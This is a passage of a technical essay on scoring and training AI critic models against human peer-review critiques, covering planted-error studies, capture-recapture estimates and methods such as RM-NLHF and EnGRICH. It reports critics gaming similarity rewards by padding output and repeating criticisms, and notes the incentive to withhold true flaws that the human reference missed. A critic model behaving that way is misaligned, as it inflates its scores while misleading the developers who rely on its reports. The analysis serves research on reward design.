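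If, hypothetically, each reviewer had a 60% chance of finding each of three easy errors and a 13% chance of finding each of six hard ones, a reviewer would still report 2.58 errors on average. But three pooled reviews would contain only about 4.9 errors, because each easy error would have a 94% chance of appearing and each hard one a 34% chance. Pooling more reviews therefore tends to add the easy errors first.

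Detection also varied with the reviewer's verdict. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had found the biased randomisation, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Finding the error may have led them to reject the paper, or more careful reviewers may have been more likely both to find the error and to reject. Either way, a reference critique from a reviewer who liked the paper is more likely to omit a major flaw.

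Reviewers may leave out flaws they noticed. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer from another *BMJ* experiment, with eight planted errors in one paper, recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look for more if the editors wanted. This doesn't affect scoring, since a candidate critique gets no credit for a flaw the reviewer saw but left out. But studies with many errors in one paper may underestimate how often reviewers would report a single fatal one.

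Some flaws are hard to find only because reviewers don't look for them. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, 119 early-career reviewers checked reports of randomised trials with an online tool based on CONSORT, a reporting standard for such trials. They identified 84% of the inadequately reported items, compared with 19% in ordinary peer review, but also raised more false alarms. Reminding reviewers to use a checklist seems to help much less. A ten-study review by Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, found that reminder emails probably had little or no effect on the completeness of reporting, and that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

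None of these studies shows that the errors reviewers miss are the most important ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* found that AI reviewers generally caught more errors as severity rose from subtle to blatant, but its subtle errors include typos, and its blatant ones include contradictions between the abstract and the body. A reference critique that omitted only the subtle errors would therefore leave out little of importance.

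OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) used two sets of programs with known bugs. In one set, a human rater had already noticed a bug while marking a model's answer. In the other, contractors had inserted the bugs. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and also more severe on average, so difficulty and severity can go together. The inserted bugs are not a natural sample, however, because the contractors chose what to insert.

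The first set also illustrates a problem with choosing test items by whether their reference includes a known flaw. Suppose half of a collection's papers have a decisive flaw that each reviewer reports 60% of the time, and half have one that each reports 5% of the time. If evaluators keep only the papers where at least one of three reviewers reported the flaw, the share of hard papers falls from 50% to 13%. Every reference in the resulting test contains the decisive flaw, but the test provides little information about performance on hard items.

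The planted-error studies support the premise that reviewers miss many serious errors and find some much more often than others. The rest of the argument is calculation. It assumes a 5% detection rate, and no study cited here compares similarity scores on easy and hard items. The half-F1 rule shows that existing critics would raise their expected score by holding back true points, but not that they do so.

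### Estimating how many flaws a reference lacks

Evaluators can estimate how many flaws a set of reviews has missed without finding them. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches $n_1$ animals, marks them and lets them go. Later, the biologist catches $n_2$ animals and finds that $m$ of them are marked. If the marked share of the second catch equals the marked share of the whole population, the population is:

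$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Software engineers apply the formula to inspections, with defects in place of animals and inspectors in place of trapping days. If one referee reports six flaws in a paper, another reports five, and three are the same, the estimated total is 10. The two have found eight between them, so about two remain. False criticisms have to be removed before the calculation. If one criticism from each referee were false and not shared by the other, the estimated total would be $5 \times 4 / 3$, or about 6.7. The two would have found six real flaws, so the estimated number missing would fall from 2 to 0.7.

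The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. If they aren't, and two equally able referees work independently, each reports about $N\bar{p}$ flaws, where $\bar{p}$ is the average detection rate. The expected overlap is $N$ times the average of $p^2$, so the estimate comes out at roughly:

$$\hat{N} \approx N \cdot \frac{\bar{p}^{\,2}}{\overline{p^2}}$$

The average of the squares is larger than the square of the average unless all the rates are the same, so the estimate is too low. For example, a paper might have ten flaws that each referee finds 60% of the time and ten that each finds 5% of the time. On average, each referee reports 6.5 flaws, they have 3.6 in common, and their combined reference contains 9.4 distinct flaws. The formula estimates a total of 11.7, which would make the reference 80% complete, but it contains only 47% of the 20 flaws. Almost all the shared flaws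 are easy ones, and the referees' agreement on those makes it look as if little is left to find.

Tests on real inspections show the same bias. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) tested several estimators on software requirements documents with known defects, which professionals at NASA had inspected. One document, a 17-page specification for a cash machine, had 29 defects. For each document, the paper compared the true count with estimates from every possible group of inspectors. The estimates were usually too low. No estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and many papers have only three referees.

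Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also attribute such underestimates to assumptions that don't fully hold in software development. One response is an estimator that allows for unequal difficulty, called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it adds to the number of distinct flaws found, $D$, most of the number that exactly one of the $k$ reviewers found, $f_1$:

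$$\hat{N} = D + \frac{k-1}{k}\,f_1$$

Briand and colleagues recommended a jackknife estimator for four or five inspectors. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004), a review of the field, reports that most evaluations led to the same recommendation. The rough figure of 4,900 missing code comments above comes from Chao's estimator. In Briand and colleagues' tests, that estimator often had a smaller typical error but occasionally gave extreme overestimates.

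Even the jackknife does little to account for flaws that hardly anyone finds. Four referees together find an average of 11.6 of the same 20 flaws, including 3.3 that only one of them finds. The simple jackknife estimates a total of 14.0. The reference would appear 83% complete when it contains 58% of the flaws, and it would still lack more than eight of the ten hard ones.

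## Training critics to resemble human critiques

Errors in a similarity score change what a critic writes if developers use the score as a reward in training, but not if they only use it to rank critics.

Three of the four studies below use reinforcement learning. The critic writes several critiques of the same item, and a program scores each one. Training then makes critiques that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Suppose half of the attempts resemble candidate A from the patients example, half resemble candidate B, and the referee missed the leak. With perfect matching, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0, so the average is 0.40. Training therefore pushes the critic towards complaining about baselines and writing and away from reporting the leak, and this becomes a habit after enough similar papers.

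If matching errors favour a particular way of writing, the critic can also learn to write that way more often. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a critic rewarded for recall learned to make far too many points and did worse on benchmarks. The researchers switched the reward to F1, but after long training the critic began to repeat identical criticisms. Its outputs became very long and its similarity reward kept rising, while its verdicts became less accurate.

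The judge had presumably counted a repeated point as several matches. Critics rarely repeat points like this unless they are rewarded for it, so an evaluator who used the judge only to rank critics might never have noticed the fault. The researchers now tell the judge to give a score of zero to any critique that repeats a point.

### Rewarding the reason as well as the verdict

The method in that paper, RM-NLHF, trains critics that compare two chatbot answers to the same question. The critic writes a critique and then names the better answer. Developers usually reward only the verdict, which a critic can guess correctly half the time. In one of the paper's examples, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The critic called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human reviewer also chose the first, but did so because the second contained historical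 errors.

The paper reports that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's came with flawed critiques. A critique was counted as flawed if it differed too much from the human critique, even if it gave another valid reason, so these figures probably overstate how often the models guessed.

RM-NLHF adds a bonus for giving the human's reason:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format} \\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 > 0.5 \\ 1 & \text{if the verdict is right and } F_1 \le 0.5 \end{cases}$$

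The weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The F1 score compares only key arguments, which the judge's instructions define as reasons strong enough to justify the verdict on their own. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same answer, either both as a strength or both as a weakness. If the human critique identifies a fatal error, such as a critical factual mistake or a harmful statement, the judge ignores the rest of that critique, and the candidate matches only if it identifies the same error in the same answer.

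The fatal-error rule corrects the weighting failure whenever the human has found the decisive flaw. If a judge applied it to the patients example and treated the leak as fatal, B would score 1 and A would score 0. A candidate also can't earn the bonus by listing every argument it can think of. With one reference argument and $a$ arguments in the candidate, a match gives an F1 of $2/(1+a)$, which exceeds 0.5 only if $a$ is 1 or 2.

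The same threshold can also penalize a critic for making a valid point that the human missed. Suppose the human critique gives two key arguments, neither of them fatal, and the candidate makes one of them. Its F1 is 2/3, so it gets the bonus. If it adds a second decisive reason that is true but missing from the human critique, its F1 falls to 1/2 and it loses the bonus. Under the half-F1 rule above, an unmatched point lowered the score slightly, but here it can remove all the credit for the critic's reasoning. The judge also compares only the two critiques, without the answers, so it can't check whether a fatal error reported by the human is real.

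To test whether critiques that resemble the human critique are more likely to be correct, the researchers labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini agreed with 86% of the labels when it compared each critique's key arguments with the human critique, and with only 49% when it judged the critique directly. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 92% and 73%. This supports using a reference, but with only 49 critiques, GPT-5-mini's true agreement rate when using the comparison could be from about 73% to 93%.

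When GPT-4o-mini judged critiques directly, it agreed with only 27% of the labels, which is worse than guessing. It most likely approved nearly every critique in a sample where most were wrong. If so, rejecting every critique would have matched about 73% of the labels, and 86% is only about 13 points better than that.

This result contrasts with the study by Kim and colleagues, where AI criticisms that matched a human one were hardly more likely to be correct than those that didn't. This may be because a paper can have many valid criticisms, while two short answers may differ in only one or two ways that matter.

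### What the bonus gained

On seven benchmarks of paired answers, the 7-billion-parameter critic chose the better answer 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for the same critic trained without the bonus. It improved on all seven, by between 0.4 and 3.2 points. (The paper's printed averages suggest a gain of 3.2 points instead of 1.9, but its figure for the full method leaves out the seventh benchmark.)

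These figures measure verdicts, but the paper also examined the words in the critiques. The critic trained with the bonus used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the critic trained on verdicts alone. It wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. This could mean that it found more errors, or that it had learned to write like a human who had found more errors.

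An editing test provides better evidence because it doesn't compare the critique with a reference. According to the paper, RM-NLHF selected two answers to each question, and each critic critiqued them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then revised the answers and was told to make only the changes requested in the critique. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, 143 of the revised programs were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques and 135 with those of the verdict-only critic. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, 68.4% and 67.0% of the revised answers were correct, respectively.

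Much of the advantage may come from revisions that do less damage to the programs. When RM-NLHF picked the best of eight programs without any editing, 141 of its picks were correct. If the editing test started from the same programs, revision with RM-NLHF's critiques gained two correct programs, while revision with the other critic's lost six. Greater similarity to human critiques therefore came with somewhat more useful critiques of code and mathematics, though the differences are small.

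### Learning what a good critique should cover

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnGRICH* that a single similarity score leaves most of the information in a human critique unused. They use the critiques to train a second model, which writes a short checklist for each pair of answers. Of their 60,000 training pairs, 12,000 have human critiques and the rest have only a verdict.

A language model first turns each human critique into a checklist. The checklist writer learns to produce similar ones from the question and the two answers alone, with one to five points each. Another model, the verifier, then labels every point according to how the critic's text handles it: covered correctly, missing or misstated. With $m$, $u$ and $e$ points in these groups, the score is:

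$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that covers three of four points scores 6/7 (0.86) if it omits the fourth and 6/8 (0.75) if it misstates it. The reward is $1 + 0.5q$ if the critique's verdict is right and zero if it is wrong.

This score removes the penalty for true criticisms that aren't on the checklist. Every term counts points on the checklist, so a criticism outside it doesn't change the score, whether it is true or false. Padding would therefore not lower the score, although Li and colleagues report that the trained critic's outputs stayed about as long as those of its rivals.

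The checklists can also include points that no human critique mentioned. During training, the checklist writer earns a reward when its list gives higher scores to critiques with the right verdict than to those with the wrong one, so it can add points that help separate the two. This reward is its only feedback on the 48,000 pairs without human critiques. The checklists also guide the critic when all eight of its attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict. The critic receives the points that one attempt missed or misstated and tries again, without being given the right answer.

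Li and colleagues compared their method with RM-NLHF on the same data. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks for two base models:

| Training | Qwen3-4B (%) | Gemma3-12B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the verdict alone | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH without the checklist reward | 66.94 | 68.15 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

In this comparison, RM-NLHF performs almost the same as a plain reward for the verdict. Its original test used other base models and 164,000 training pairs, so the method may need more data. Researchers also don't always get the best results from a rival's method. The last two rows are a fairer test of learning from human critiques because they differ only in the checklist reward, which adds about 2.2 points.

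### Did the critiques get better?

Li and colleagues measured the critiques themselves with a different checklist from the one used in training. GPT-5.5 used the original human feedback to write a checklist for each pair, and the researchers kept those with three to seven items. GPT-5.5 then split each critique into separate claims and rated each claim against each checklist item from 0 to 1. A program chose the one-to-one matching of claims to items with the highest total rating, $M$, and the score is the familiar $2M/(a+h)$.

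One-to-one pairing stops a vague claim from matching several items. "The comparisons and the presentation need work" got 0.80 from a lenient judge in the worked example, but could get at most 2/4, or 0.50, under one-to-one pairing. However, the three-item minimum would probably exclude a human critique that makes a single decisive point from the test, because its checklist would be too short.

With Gemma3-12B, the checklist reward raised this agreement from 15.0% to 19.4%. For a critique with six claims and a list of five items, 19.4% is about one full match. The share of correct verdicts accompanied by an unreliable critique fell from 25.8% to 17.1%, but this measure also depends on the human critique because it uses RM-NLHF's similarity prompt.

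Li and colleagues also tested critiques by having two language models use them to revise answers to mathematics, programming and general questions. The revisions improved more on the models' direct answers when they used EnGRICH's critiques. This test doesn't depend on a human reference, but it isolates the quality of the critiques less well than RM-NLHF's version. Each critic chose its own two answers from a shared set of eight before critiquing them, so a critic that was only better at choosing answers would also show a larger gain.

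In another check, GPT-5.5 compared the training checklists with the answers themselves. As the researchers supplied more human critiques, more of the checklists were correct on every point. This suggests that the checklist writer learns to make true statements from human critiques. The check ignores omissions, so a checklist with one true but trivial point would pass.

### Peer reviews as the target

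The similarity reward in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* is simpler, and its items are research papers. Because word overlap gives no credit for synonyms, the paper uses POLAR, a model that learned to tell whether two texts come from the same policy, meaning the same way of responding. The raw score $s$ becomes a reward between −2 and 2:

$$r = 2\tanh(s/10)$$

Scoring by similarity may reward a review for reading like the referee's even if it makes different points. The reward also isn't based on a fatal-error rule or a correct verdict. The researchers left out the reviewers' ratings because these often change after the authors reply. They also removed the papers' appendices, so the critic can't find a flawed lemma if its proof is in an appendix.

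The rest of the reward covers format, use of a search tool and citations. The table compares the base model with InternReviewer, using average scores on test papers:

| Part of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the human review (approximate) | −0.46 | −0.18 |
| Format and length | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Use of the search tool | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Citations match the reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 |
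| Cited papers appear in the search results | −0.82 | 0.86 |

Citations account for about 3.4 of the 3.9 points gained. The reviews are more correct in one way, because they now mostly cite papers that the search found. But the check covers only titles and identifiers, so a review could still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper doesn't make.

The gain in similarity is smaller and depends on the measure. A second model, not used in the reward, also rated the trained critic's reviews closer to the human ones, at 0.90 instead of 0.79. ROUGE-1 rose slightly, while ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 fell. None of these scores measures whether the reviews found more real flaws. The paper also describes a study in which people choose the better of two reviews, but they judge correctness together with depth, clarity and rigour, so their preferences wouldn't isolate correctness either.

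In *PeerCheck*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) also try to make model reviews resemble human ones, but without training. They found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 put more emphasis on theory, while human reviewers put more on methods and experiments. Asking the models to reason step by step made their reviews significantly more similar to human ones. Giving them retrieved documents had mixed effects and sometimes lowered review quality.

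A rise in similarity would not show whether the models had found more flaws or had only shifted their focus to the topics that referees discuss. The shift in focus seems to have happened when Shin and colleagues trained GPT-4o on expert reviews.

### Learning to reason, or to stop where humans stopped

Training on human critiques is easiest to justify when the alternative is to reward only the verdict. If all eight of a critic's attempts at a pair reach the right verdict, they earn the same reward, and the critic learns nothing from the pair. Comparing the attempts with a human critique can separate one that found the error from seven that praised the formatting instead. The editing tests suggest that critics learn something useful from this distinction, and that what they learn carries over to mathematics and code, where a wrong answer is a decisive flaw that a program can detect.

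Rewarding similarity to a human critique gives a critic no reason to look for flaws the human missed. On a hard item, the human critique usually omits the decisive flaw, so if the critic sometimes finds that flaw by chance, training will usually discourage the critic from reporting it.

Extending the reward to items without human critiques can also spread the human reviewers' omissions. In RM-NLHF, only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs have a human critique. An additional model, trained on those pairs, predicts the reward for the rest. If the human reviewers rarely checked arithmetic, that model is unlikely to reward a critic for checking it in the remaining pairs.

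The verdict offers some protection, depending on its source. If a program has checked which of two answers is right, a critic earns most of its reward for choosing that answer, whatever the human critique says. EnGRICH's checklist writer can then learn to include the flaw that made the other answer wrong. But if the verdict comes from human votes, voters who overlook a flaw may choose the flawed answer. A critic that notices the flaw and chooses the other answer then gets zero, whatever its reasons. Peer review usually has no checked verdict to offer this protection.

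The editing tests don't show which effect is larger on hard items, because they don't separate flaws that most people would find from flaws that few would. A direct test would be to plant both kinds in a set of items and compare the same critic before and after training. If training on human critiques teaches the critic to reason, it should find more of both kinds. If it teaches the critic to stop where humans stop, the critic should find more of the easy flaws but the same number or fewer of the hard ones.
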